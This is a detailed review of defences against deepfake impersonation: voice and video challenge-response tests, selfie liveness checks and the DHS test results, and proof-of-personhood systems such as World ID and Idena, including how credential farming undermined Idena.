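Yasur and colleagues' system, D-CAPTCHA, begins by recording callers as they state their names. It then plays an instruction, for example to knock three times while introducing yourself, followed by a tone. The caller's response has to pass four checks:

- **Realism:** a detector looks for distortion in the sound.
- **Identity:** the voice must match the one that gave the name, in case an impostor switches the software off during the task.
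- **Task:** a classifier confirms that the caller did what the instruction required.
- **Time:** the response must begin within about a second of the tone.

If the response passes, the system plays the recorded name to the recipient, who decides whether to accept the call. The identity check can only confirm that the voice stayed the same, so the recipient still has to judge whether it belongs to the right person.

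Twenty volunteers recorded 3,317 responses to nine tasks, including singing, clapping and coughing. The researchers turned these into fakes with the most convincing of five voice converters. D-CAPTCHA classified 91% to 100% of responses correctly, depending on the task, compared with 71% for the best detector on ordinary speech without a challenge. D-CAPTCHA caught 89% to 100% of the fakes and wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of the genuine responses. The researchers did not evaluate the time check.

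The comparison with 71% overstates how much the tasks distorted the fakes, because that figure comes from a realism detector alone, whereas D-CAPTCHA combined realism, task and identity checks. For realism alone, the highest AUC was 95.2% on ordinary speech and 98.2% on any challenge, and one of the five detectors did worse on every challenge than on ordinary speech. Much of the improvement probably came from checking that the caller had performed the task in the same voice.

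Even a low rate of false rejection is a problem when impostors are rare. Suppose one caller in a thousand is an impostor, and a test catches 95% of impostors but also rejects 2% of honest callers. Out of 100,000 calls, it would stop 95 impostors and turn away about 2,000 honest people. Yasur and colleagues suggest avoiding this by testing only some calls, such as those from unknown numbers or on sensitive matters that come up during the call.

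### Human listeners and a machine judge

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of voice tasks at New York University with 100 participants. The researchers collected 18,600 genuine recordings and made 1.6 million fakes with a newer voice converter. Their automated judge checked whether the caller had performed the task and whether the speech was intelligible and sounded natural.

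The machine's AUC was 56.0% on ordinary speech, little better than guessing. It averaged about 74% across all twenty tasks and 88.7% on the ten best, though the second figure is probably a little too high because the researchers chose those ten using the same data. The AUC was 97% for speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth, 92% for whispering, and only 51% for clapping.

People then listened to a harder selection, made up of clips that sounded natural and fakes that closely matched their targets. Without help they were right 52.2% of the time on ordinary speech and about 75% of the time on the ten tasks. Mittal and colleagues next compared ways of combining people with the machine, counting ordinary speech and the ten tasks together:

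| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People, after seeing the machine's verdict | 79.4% |
| Whichever of the two is more confident | 84.5% |
| Machine alone | 87.7% |

People corrected their answer in 45.4% of cases where they were wrong and the machine was right, but switched to a wrong answer in 29.8% of cases where the reverse was true. In the third arrangement, people made 56% of the decisions, and accuracy was lower than when the machine made all of them. The researchers keep people involved because software makes mistakes and a call, unlike an email in a spam folder, cannot be recovered after it ends.

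Without any challenge, the combined method was right 88.4% of the time, more often than on six of the ten tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, including the machine's accuracy on ordinary speech in the full collection, which was little better than guessing. The benefit of adding challenges may therefore depend heavily on which clips the researchers selected.

A task takes the caller about six seconds, but honest people do not always manage it. When participants tried to speak while holding their noses, reviewers recognised the task in only 43% of the recordings, and the researchers dropped it. They say a fairer system would adjust its thresholds for people with speech impediments. Participants recorded themselves on computers and phones instead of speaking over a live call, so the results do not reflect much of the distortion a poor connection adds.

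### Light from the caller's own screen

In active illumination, the verifier changes what appears on the caller's screen and checks whether the light on the caller's face changes to match. *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) proposed this because callers normally sit in front of a light source that the verifier can influence. The light on a real face changes with the screen, but a face-swap program has to generate the same change in time. The caller doesn't have to do anything, so this is easier than a gesture for someone who has difficulty moving. Flashing patterns could still be unpleasant or unsafe for people sensitive to them.

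Room lighting and make-up can hide the effect on skin. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) therefore uses the cornea, the clear front of the eye, which reflects like a small curved mirror. The verifier briefly shows a simple shape, such as a coloured triangle on a white background. Software finds the caller's irises in the video, converts the reflection to black and white, and compares it with the shape at several sizes. A poor match suggests a deepfake.

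The difficulty is that the reflection is tiny. Guo and colleagues estimate its height in pixels as

hrfM / (wd(d − f))

where h is the height of the shape on the screen, r the radius of the eyeball, f the camera's focal length, M the number of pixel rows on the sensor, w the sensor's height and d the distance from the eye to the screen. For a 14.5 cm shape, a typical 720-row laptop camera and a distance of 30 cm, the reflection is about 16 pixels high. Since d appears twice in the denominator, doubling the distance to 60 cm leaves only about 4 pixels. A triangle and a diamond would be hard to tell apart at that size, even before the call software compresses the picture.

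The researchers filmed two people at about 30 cm and made fakes with two programs available at the time. The shapes appeared in the real eyes, but the fake eyes showed almost no match. This supports the basic idea, but a test on two people is too small to show how often the method would reject honest callers who wear glasses, sit further back or have a poor camera. The software also took four seconds to process each frame.

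Later work has tried to make such checks less intrusive. *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (2024) replaces the special patterns with whatever the verifier is already sharing, such as lecture slides, but needs earlier video of each user to train a personal model. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) makes the caller's phone vibrate as a related check. The vibration blurs a real face, and the system looks for the same blur in the video it receives.

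### Retests against newer fakes

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent retest of gestures. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 as impostors using one of two publicly available face-swap programs. The impostors fed the altered video through a virtual camera, which is an injection attack. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions.

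An existing detector with no special training on these programs had an AUC of 87.8% while callers held still. When the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions, the AUC rose to 98.8%. Some of that gain may come from averaging over more video, since the study had no equally long video of callers holding still for comparison.

The results for individual kinds of action were much less decisive. Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 84.7% to 92.7% against one program and from 91.0% to 94.3% against the other, but with only six volunteers, both gains could be due to chance. Changing expression made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made the second program's fakes harder to detect than when the caller did nothing, lowering the AUC from 91.0% to 84.0%.

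That second program had a feature that keeps hands and other objects visible in front of the swapped face. Firc and colleagues did not test the program without this feature, so they cannot be sure the feature caused the drop. That explanation does fit the earlier finding that a hand over the face worked mainly because the hand disappeared. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the 2026 figures measure only visible flaws and cover only sessions in which callers completed every action.

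The impostors were also slower, typically taking 4.0 and 3.6 seconds to complete an action with the two programs, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine callers. Timing alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 73.2%. A slow connection or a caller who moves slowly could cause the same delay, so a strict time limit would penalise some honest people.

The full system accepted two of the 72 impostor sessions and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones, a false rejection rate of 11.1%. With so few sessions, the true rate could easily be half or double that. Ordinary callers might fail more often, because the volunteers had good daylight and steady 720p video, and the researchers left out sessions that timed out.

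| Challenge | Later test against different or newer fakes |
|---|---|
| Turning the head | 2026: probably some benefit, but uncertain |
| Changing expression | 2026: no clear benefit |
| Covering the face with a hand | 2026: uncertain benefit against one program, harmful against another |
| Sunglasses or a face mask | None found |
| Pressing on the face or sticking out the tongue | None found |
| Screen light, corneal reflection or phone vibration | None found |
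| The nine D-CAPTCHA voice tasks | 2024: six ineffective against a newer converter |
| The ten voice tasks selected for PITCH | None found against 2025 or 2026 converters |

Even the 2026 study only partly tests current technology, since Guo and colleagues had already used one of its two programs in 2022. The PITCH researchers did not test commercial voice generators. Much of the newer research involves no task for the caller. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) estimate where on the screen the caller is looking. *RTCFake* (2026) tests fake-voice detectors on 600 hours of speech sent through real call platforms.

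An early proposal, *DF-Captcha* (2022), argues that defenders have the advantage because inventing a challenge is easier than improving a deepfake. Mittal and colleagues go further in PITCH, but the evidence does not support their claim that some voice challenge will always defeat the fakes. They reason that generative models do not simulate the physics of speech, yet a model can learn to imitate the sound of a whisper without simulating a throat. A single newer converter also defeated six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks. As with CAPTCHA puzzles, each new task also needs testing on honest people and on the latest fakes.

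### Calling back or using an agreed phrase

An employee who receives an urgent request from the finance chief can check it with a callback, which means hanging up and calling a number already in the company directory. This check doesn't depend on judging the face or voice, so a better deepfake doesn't help an impostor pass it. Firc and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which someone transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. Calling the real one would probably have exposed the fraud.

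Calling back to verify someone's identity works only if the number comes from a source other than the suspicious call and the impostor has not stolen the phone or diverted the line. Mittal and colleagues consider calling back and asking personal questions good precautions for families. They think the problem is harder for banks, insurers and government agencies, whose contact centres handle millions of calls a day and may have no earlier record to help them recognise a caller.

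An agreed phrase is a secret that two people share in advance, so cloning a voice does not reveal it. It suits many people who could not perform a physical challenge, but a frightened relative may forget it, and anyone who overhears it can use it later. The challenge studies do not measure how often callbacks or agreed phrases stop impostors, so the case for them is based on reasoning, not on a comparison of detection rates.

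A verifier can also use both approaches. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026), which tests a detector for converted voices, suggests responding to an alert by verifying further or moving to a safer channel. A caller who fails a challenge because of a bad microphone could then prove their identity by answering a callback.

None of these methods is much use when a real person takes the call and an impostor tells them what to say. The face and voice are genuine, so the caller passes every challenge, and a callback may reach the same person while the coaching continues. A job applicant may also let someone more skilled impersonate them in an interview. The applicant can share any agreed phrase and supply plenty of varied footage for the fake. A physical challenge still tests the deepfake software, but Mittal and colleagues found with their stronger fake that varied footage makes the test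 easier to pass.

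## Selfie liveness checks for opening accounts

A bank that opens accounts online usually has no earlier record of an applicant's face and no trusted phone number to call. It asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, then uses software to decide whether the selfie shows a living person who matches the document. In US government tests, the best liveness products stopped nearly all fakes held up to a camera and turned away few genuine users, but most products did not do both. The published results contain little information about video that an impostor feeds into the system in place of the camera's output.

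### From document photo to decision

The applicant first photographs a passport, driver's licence or identity card, and software judges whether the document is genuine. Some documents also have a chip that a phone can read. The chip can supply a digital portrait of the holder and signed data that the verifier can check against the issuer's public key (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*). If the document has no chip, the software can judge it only from the photo.

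Next the applicant takes a selfie, often with an app that waits until the face is centred. Liveness detection software then scores the image or video for signs that a living person is present, and the operator sets the score needed to pass. A separate face matcher compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. The matcher cannot replace the liveness check, because a good photo of the right person will also match well. Finally, the bank accepts the applicant, rejects them or asks for more evidence.

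The face match should stop a thief who uses a stolen passport and their own face, and the liveness check should stop one who holds up a photo of the victim. Neither will stop an impostor whose forged document has their own photo, because the selfie is live and matches the document. Only the document check can catch that fraud, and it performed worst in the government's 2025 tests. Of the seven document-checking products covered in Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one met the target for false acceptance, a different one met the target for false rejection, and none met both.

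### Active and passive checks

In an active liveness check, the applicant performs a task. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) lists turning the head, blinking, following a moving dot and reading out a random string. Some products instead flash a series of colours on the phone's screen and check for the same colours on the face, much like active illumination in video calls. As in other challenge-response tests, the sequence must be unpredictable.

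A passive check analyses only the selfie and doesn't require the user to do anything else. Like background scoring on a website, it is not strictly a challenge-response test. It may look for the way skin scatters light, the patterns that appear when a camera films a screen, or faint colour changes caused by the pulse. Rijo says passive checks are faster and reject fewer genuine users, so services with many customers prefer them. They are also easier for people who would struggle to follow a dot or turn their head.

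*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) treats liveness detection as one part of a wider effort to spot fakes. A fraudulent application can still pass a liveness check, because someone whom a criminal forces to take a selfie is alive and present and matches the document.

### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a real camera a fake, such as a photo, mask or screen. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds false images into the system in place of the camera's output.

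A challenge such as turning the head works well against a photo because a photo cannot move. A recorded video shows only the movements the person made during filming. These limits don't depend on how good AI is, but a program that animates a face on demand has neither of them. Rantahalvari and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which a face animated from a single photograph could pass representative commercial liveness systems.

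If an impostor plays the animation on a screen in front of the phone, the verifier may detect the screen because it is flat, reflects light differently from skin, and can leave visible patterns in the picture. Injected video bypasses the camera, so it need not contain any of these traces. A passive check must then find flaws in the generated face itself, which is much harder and gets harder as generators improve.

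An active check also relies on the applicant's phone. If the bank asks the applicant to look left and receives a video of a head turning left, it can conclude only that something produced a suitable video in time. It can't conclude that a person turned their head unless it assumes that the phone sent what its camera recorded, and the phone belongs to the applicant, who may be the impostor. Asking for a harder movement requires more capable face-generating software, but the bank still has to make the same assumption about the phone.

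One response is to collect evidence from other parts of the phone, for example through hardware attestation. Rantahalvari and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells identity checks, tested whether the phone's motion sensors could help. A phone moves slightly when someone holds it to take a selfie but stays still on a stand. The researchers recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 volunteers and trained detectors to recognize normal movement.

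The detectors rejected every attempt in which the phone lay still. But across all the simulated attacks, one detector accepted 43.8% while rejecting no genuine users, and another accepted 32.0% while rejecting 2.4% of them. None of the attacks involved real injection. The researchers also note that an impostor who controls the phone could replace the video and leave the genuine motion data untouched, so they propose using motion only as supporting evidence.

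### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a product detects presentation attacks. It defines a false acceptance rate for fakes, which it calls APCER, and a false rejection rate for genuine users, which it calls BPCER. Testers calculate the first separately for each type of fake and report the worst result. An invented example shows why this matters:

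| Shown to the camera | Attempts | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photos | 200 | 2 accepted | 1% |
| Videos on a screen | 200 | 6 accepted | 3% |
| Masks | 200 | 22 accepted | 11% |
| Genuine users | 500 | 20 rejected | 4% |

The product let through 5% of all fakes but 11% of masks. Its reported false acceptance rate is 11%, because an impostor who knew its weakness would wear a mask. Its false rejection rate is 4%. A buyer needs both rates, since a vendor can lower one by letting the other rise.

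According to Rijo, the basic test at iBeta, a leading commercial laboratory, consists of 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts. These samples are small, so a product that stops all 150 attacks could still have an underlying false acceptance rate of about 2%, and one that accepts all 50 genuine attempts could still reject nearly 6% of genuine users. At its first two levels, iBeta now passes products that reject up to 15% of genuine attempts. Vendors often call iBeta's reports certification, but the laboratory itself describes them as evidence of conformance.

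ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, defines types of injection attack and a way to evaluate defences against them, including tests with genuine users. ETSI TS 119 461, also European, sets rules for identity checks by trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. Rantahalvari and colleagues say it requires independent injection testing under CEN/TS 18099. Rijo reports that an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development. Until rules like these apply more widely, a buyer has to ask a vendor about injection separately, because a good ISO/IEC 30107-3 result doesn't show whether a product resists injection attacks.

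### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The most informative public tests come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which invites vendors to submit products to its Maryland Test Facility. It first ran a demonstration in 2024, then the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025. DHS publishes the results without naming the vendors.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the 2024 demonstration, which tested six active and 15 passive liveness products on 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. The active products accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. The median passive product made no errors with genuine users, but the worst accepted only 62%. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. One product had an error rate of 88% on attacks using screens and printouts,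 where the median was 2%.

Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* listed high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks among the threats for the 2025 liveness tests. The Department of Homeland Security set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure, and the minimum standard for the false rejection rate was 5%. The table combines the counts in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* with those in its later report on the same tests, *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*.

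| Met at least the minimum standard for | Active products (of 6) | Passive products (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | 2 | 8 |
| False acceptance | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Most of the passive products were easy for genuine users but let too many fakes through. Paravision's was the exception, accepting 1.7% of attacks and rejecting fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The active product that met both standards, from Idemia Public Security, accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds. Identy.io's active product stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, slightly too many to meet the minimum standard.

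These results are among the best, and the vendors behind them chose to identify themselves. A company whose product did badly can stay anonymous, so customers cannot look up the results for most products on the market, and a product advertised as "tested by DHS" could have scored anywhere in the range.

Paravision's chief product officer said the results show that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option. One strong passive product supports that, but the other eleven missed the security standard. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) also explains that the active evaluation covered the whole capture process with real users, while the passive one used samples collected earlier. An applicant's misunderstanding of an instruction could therefore count against an active product but not a passive one.

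### Dim rooms, different phones and older applicants

Testing with good selfies can overstate how well a passive product will work in ordinary use. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this for DHS with 634 paid volunteers, three phone models and nine commercial passive products. Each vendor had set its product to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers considered a product good enough if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone.

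| How the volunteers took the selfie | Average false rejection | Highest for any product and phone | Products below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding them | 4% | 44% | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level light, with only an app guiding them | 8% | 39% | 4 of 9 |
| Dim light, with staff guiding them | 14% | 66% | 1 of 9 |

The product with the 66% rejection rate rejected nobody in office light. In the same dim light, it rejected only 4% of users on another phone. A bank that tested it on a few phones in a bright office would not have known that customers applying from home in the evening might fail.

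Howard and colleagues also see a security risk, though they did not test attacks. Nearly all applicants are genuine, so a bank that receives complaints may lower the pass score to let more people through. More fakes would then pass in every kind of light, including conditions where the product had worked well.

The document check and face match add errors of their own. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports a DHS evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document, matching and liveness products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met both the security and the usability targets. SAIC sells testing services, but a DHS official reported similarly poor results in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*, with only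 5% of the combinations accepting at least 90% of genuine users. Three independent steps that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46%, so moderate error rates at each step could produce the median result.

Face matching is the strongest of the three steps. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reported that five of 16 vendors met all the goals in a 2025 test with 1,632 volunteers. The median product was about 11 times more likely to confuse two people of similar demographics than two people chosen at random. Thieves can pick victims who resemble them, so the error rate for random pairs understates the risk.

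Error rates also vary with age. In the 2024 demonstration, active liveness products had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those 46 and over. Paravision, which has an interest in promoting passive checks, says DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active products in 2025. The published averages do not show why. Older people may have more trouble with the movements, the instructions or the phone, and each cause would need a different remedy.

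In a separate study of five complete identity-checking products, the median product accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups, according to SAIC. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* found two of the five equitable and two unequal for certain groups. A bank can therefore reduce unfair rejections by choosing a different product, but it needs each product's results by demographic group to choose one.

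### The 2026 extension

Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, that DHS was extending the Rally to AI-made identity documents and deepfakes. The document tests could matter at least as much as the deepfake tests, because products did so badly on forgeries in 2025.

For the deepfake results to be useful, DHS would need to report separately on deepfakes that impostors show on a screen and those they inject. A product that detects screens well might stop nearly all of the first group without recognising a single generated face. Its combined score would then look reassuring to a bank mainly worried about injection.

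### Counts of detected fraud

CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reported in November that deepfake detections had risen 165% in a year. The figure comes from Entrust, which sells identity checks, and reached CyberSec24 through another news site. Like most fraud statistics from vendors, it counts the attempts the company caught.

A vendor's count of detected deepfakes can rise without any increase in fraud. If impostors make 10,000 attempts a year and the vendor's detector improves from catching 20% to catching 53%, detections rise 165%, from 2,000 to 5,300, while successful attempts fall. The count can also stay flat while fraud grows, if deepfakes improve and the detector misses more of them. It also changes when the vendor gains or loses customers.

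Vendors may not mean the same thing by "deepfake". CyberSec24 notes that some criminals replay genuine photos and videos stolen from the victim, which involves no AI. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have published a taxonomy to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. Shared categories would make detection counts easier to compare, but the counts still would not measure how many impostors got through. A bank could estimate that number by tracing accounts it approved and later found to be fraudulent, although it would miss any that nobody had reported.

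## World ID and other proofs of personhood

A bank's liveness check can show that an applicant is alive and present, but not whether the same person has already opened ten accounts under other names. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent that by limiting each person to one account. World ID, the largest such system, scans a person's irises once and relies on cryptography after that. The cryptography remains secure as AI models improve, but it can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. On Idena, a smaller network that tested its members with live puzzles, 23 operators came to control about 40% of the accounts, mostly by paying people to take the tests.

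### Why uniqueness is harder to prove

A person with a thousand accounts can pass a test for humans a thousand times, because every answer comes from a human. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones. A test for humans would catch few of the duplicates.

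Extra accounts can greatly increase a person's voting power. Some online organisations limit the influence of their richest members with quadratic voting, which makes a member's voting power the square root of the tokens they hold. An account with 10,000 tokens has a voting power of 100. If its owner spreads the tokens evenly over 100 accounts, each has a power of 10 and together they have 1,000. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calls this Sybil splitting and discusses proof of personhood as one defence.

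A verifier can check whether a claimant is human by examining only that person, but checking whether they are new requires comparing them with everyone already enrolled. Each comparison can produce a false match. If a system confuses two different people with probability p, and N people have already enrolled, it will wrongly reject a newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 18 million people enrolled and p at one in a billion, it would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers. A face matcher that confuses one pair in 10,000 may be accurate enough to compare a selfie with a passport, but at this scale it would produce about 1,800 false matches for each new applicant.

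Someone also has to keep the list of verified people. Porcelli cites John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks are always possible in a system without a central authority to certify identities. World keeps its own list, and governments already have identity registers. Idena tried to do without a list by testing everyone at the same time.

### World ID, step by step

World, formerly called Worldcoin, enrols people at a device called the Orb. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of its founders. The process has four steps:

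| Step | What happens | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | The Orb checks that a living person is present and photographs their irises | Body |
| Uniqueness check | Software turns the images into an iris code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled | Body |
| Credential | The phone stores a private key, and a public registry records the enrolment | Cryptography |
| Use on a site | The phone proves that it holds a key belonging to someone in the registry, without revealing which one | Cryptography |

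The scan takes place on the Orb, a camera that World supplies, so an impostor can't replace its output as easily as they could on their own phone, but the scan is still the weakest technical point. WorldDAO, which hosts a copy of an older World white paper, describes the Orb as the only trusted component. If someone fools or tampers with an Orb, the resulting credential is as valid as any other, and no later step can expose it. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) quotes World's own expectation that determined attackers may succeed.

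The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone sends the proof along with a number called a nullifier, calculated from the person's secret and an identifier for the site or action. If the same person tries to sign up twice, the number is the same and the site can refuse the second attempt. On another site the number is different, and nobody can match the two without the secret. According to the white paper, a site can't learn the iris code or the public key as long as the private key doesn't leak.

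Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reported that World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, uses each nullifier only once to prevent tracking across sites. The new version also replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several. Coinlive adds that users can now replace or cancel a key and appoint a recovery agent in case they lose one.

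Logging in shows a site that the phone or account holds a key that World once issued to a person. The iris scan is not repeated, so someone else may be using the key now. World has proposed matching the user's face on the phone, but Ohlhaver and colleagues note that World admits in its white paper that the phone's software and camera may not be trustworthy. Banks have the same problem when they use selfies to verify customers.

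Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people, compared with the more than three million that Ohlhaver and colleagues gave in 2024. Those 18 million are roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and the count does not show how many of them still control their credentials. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The app has been available in more than 150 countries since October. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that it handles three types of proof, but that the one called Proof of Human still requires a visit to an Orb.

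### Puzzles and parties at a fixed time

Idena is a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and collects no biometric data. Every one to three weeks, all its members take a test at the same time, currently 15:00 UTC. Each has two minutes to solve six puzzles. A puzzle shows four pictures in two orders, and the member picks the order that tells a story, such as flour, batter, a frying pan and finally pancakes. Other members make the puzzles from randomly chosen pairs of words.

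The puzzles are meant to keep out programs. Everyone starts them at the same time to keep people from holding several accounts, since someone busy with one set of six puzzles has little time for another. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that a few unusually quick people could manage two accounts and a very few could manage three.

Pseudonym parties, proposed in 2008, rely on people's physical presence instead of a puzzle. Participants gather in a closed space, the organisers shut the entrances, and each person receives one anonymous token on the way out. Several towns can hold parties at the same time, since nobody can be at two at once. In *Proof-of-Personhood*, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed tying online identities to physical people as a fairer basis for cryptocurrencies than computing power or wealth.

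A pseudonym party requires people to attend in person, so progress in AI hardly affects it. The weak points are the organisers, who could give extra tokens to their friends, and attendance. People regularly attend concerts and church services, but a website can't expect a new user to wait for next month's party.

### Idena's puzzles and better models

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) reports accuracy on Idena's puzzles of 95% for humans and 60% to 76% for competing AI teams, compared with 50% for guessing. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts between Idena's launch and May 2022. In August 2022, Idena began adding noise to the pictures to make them harder for image-recognition software.

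*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested newer models on puzzles from a collection of 11,674. The best single model was right 77.9% of the time, and combining the answers of 15 models raised this to 85.2%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when it was given written descriptions of the pictures (75.2%) than when it was given the pictures themselves (69.6%), which means that much of its difficulty was in interpreting the pictures rather than following the story.

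Idena grants its "human" status to members who have solved at least 24 puzzles with 92% accuracy. On exactly 24 puzzles, that means at least 23 correct answers. If the answers are independent, the chances are as follows:

| Who answers | Accuracy per puzzle | Chance of at least 23 correct out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 95.3% | 69% |
| Fifteen models combined | 85.2% | 11% |
| Best single model | 77.9% | 2% |

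Here repeated testing still separated people from machines fairly well, though almost a third of average members would have needed more sessions to qualify. The lower "verified" status, which already comes with voting rights, requires only 75%, and the best models exceeded that on average.

Attackers would probably get better results today, because Plesner and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier and image understanding has improved a great deal since. However, their puzzles came from Idena's early sessions, before it added the noise, because later puzzles are encrypted.

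Idena's *Flip challenge* offers prizes for software that solves the puzzles with 71% to 80% accuracy, and an undated copy of the page lists every prize as unclaimed. The unclaimed prizes are weak evidence that the puzzles still work, because the software must be open source and run offline, which excludes the leading commercial models. An attacker who could pass the test might also earn more by keeping the method secret.

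### Members who worked for someone else

Idena's worst problem came from people who passed the test honestly but on behalf of someone else. Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 per session in Idena's own currency. That was little in a rich country, but Ohlhaver and colleagues put median wages at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Operators could pay people less than the reward to spend a few minutes on the puzzles, keep the private keys to their accounts, and collect the difference.

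Idena had made it risky to buy an account outright. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a deposit, and withdrawing the deposit destroyed the account. A seller could take the buyer's money, then withdraw the deposit and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer would also have to solve puzzles for every account at each regular test. Paying the original person to take each test avoided both problems.

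Idena members noticed in 2020 that many accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. One operator then admitted to finding more than 500 people who would take the tests for pay. Some of these people used altered versions of Idena's software that hid the private key from them. Idena put its web address on the puzzle pictures to alert them, with little effect.

In March 2021 Idena let members pool their accounts openly, hoping to expose the hidden groups. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest and found signs that each pool's operator had the members' keys. After grouping pools with financial links, they counted 23 separate operators, who controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of these operators had about 19% of the accounts.

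The blockchain records show who moved the money but not what the members had agreed to. Some may have willingly let an operator handle the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most were not informed partners, since nobody advertised such a service and hardly any members complained about their operators. That argument relies on an absence of evidence, though two large operators did confirm paying people. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its currency, so neither had an obvious reason to make the network look bad.

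The pools distorted voting less than rewards because Idena gave each pool one vote, however many accounts it contained. In May 2022, members outside the pools had only 27% of the accounts but about 89% of the votes, which they used to move Idena towards a system based partly on deposits. The rule worked only because the pools had made themselves known, and an operator who wanted votes more than money could have stayed hidden.

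### The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues describe a general type of credential that a government, a company or another organisation could issue. It certifies that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. Any such system has to meet two requirements:

- **A limit on credentials:** each issuer gives a person at most one, and uses expiry dates or repeat checks to reduce theft and transfer.
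- **Unlinkable use:** the holder has a separate pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can connect them, even if they work together.

World ID is one way to meet these requirements, but the issuer does not have to use biometrics. A state could, for example, give a credential to everyone with a tax number. Adler and colleagues consider a credential issued by British Columbia particularly relevant.

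Their argument for acting now begins with two trends in AI. Fake people are becoming harder to recognise, since a model can write posts, generate a face and browse like an ordinary user. They are also becoming cheaper to run. A thousand convincing accounts used to require a large staff, which limited the number and quality of the fakes. Even simple software could do damage on a large scale. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet rules.

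Detecting AI-written text would not solve this, because a thousand fake accounts can push a political message by reposting what real people have written. Limiting each person to one account works regardless of what the accounts post, and it makes bans effective because a banned user can't return with a new account. Adler and colleagues accept that a person may still hand their one account to an AI system, but they expect one account to do less harm than a thousand.

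They prefer several issuers to a single one with power over everybody's access. But a person can then collect one credential from each, so a site that accepts five issuers may have to tolerate five accounts per person. The site's protection is also only as good as its most careless issuer.

The paper's argument about scale is strong, but it depends on credentials staying scarce. Cheaper AI makes a rented credential more valuable because one operator can run every account behind it without hiring anyone to write the posts. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, although the paper endorses no particular system.

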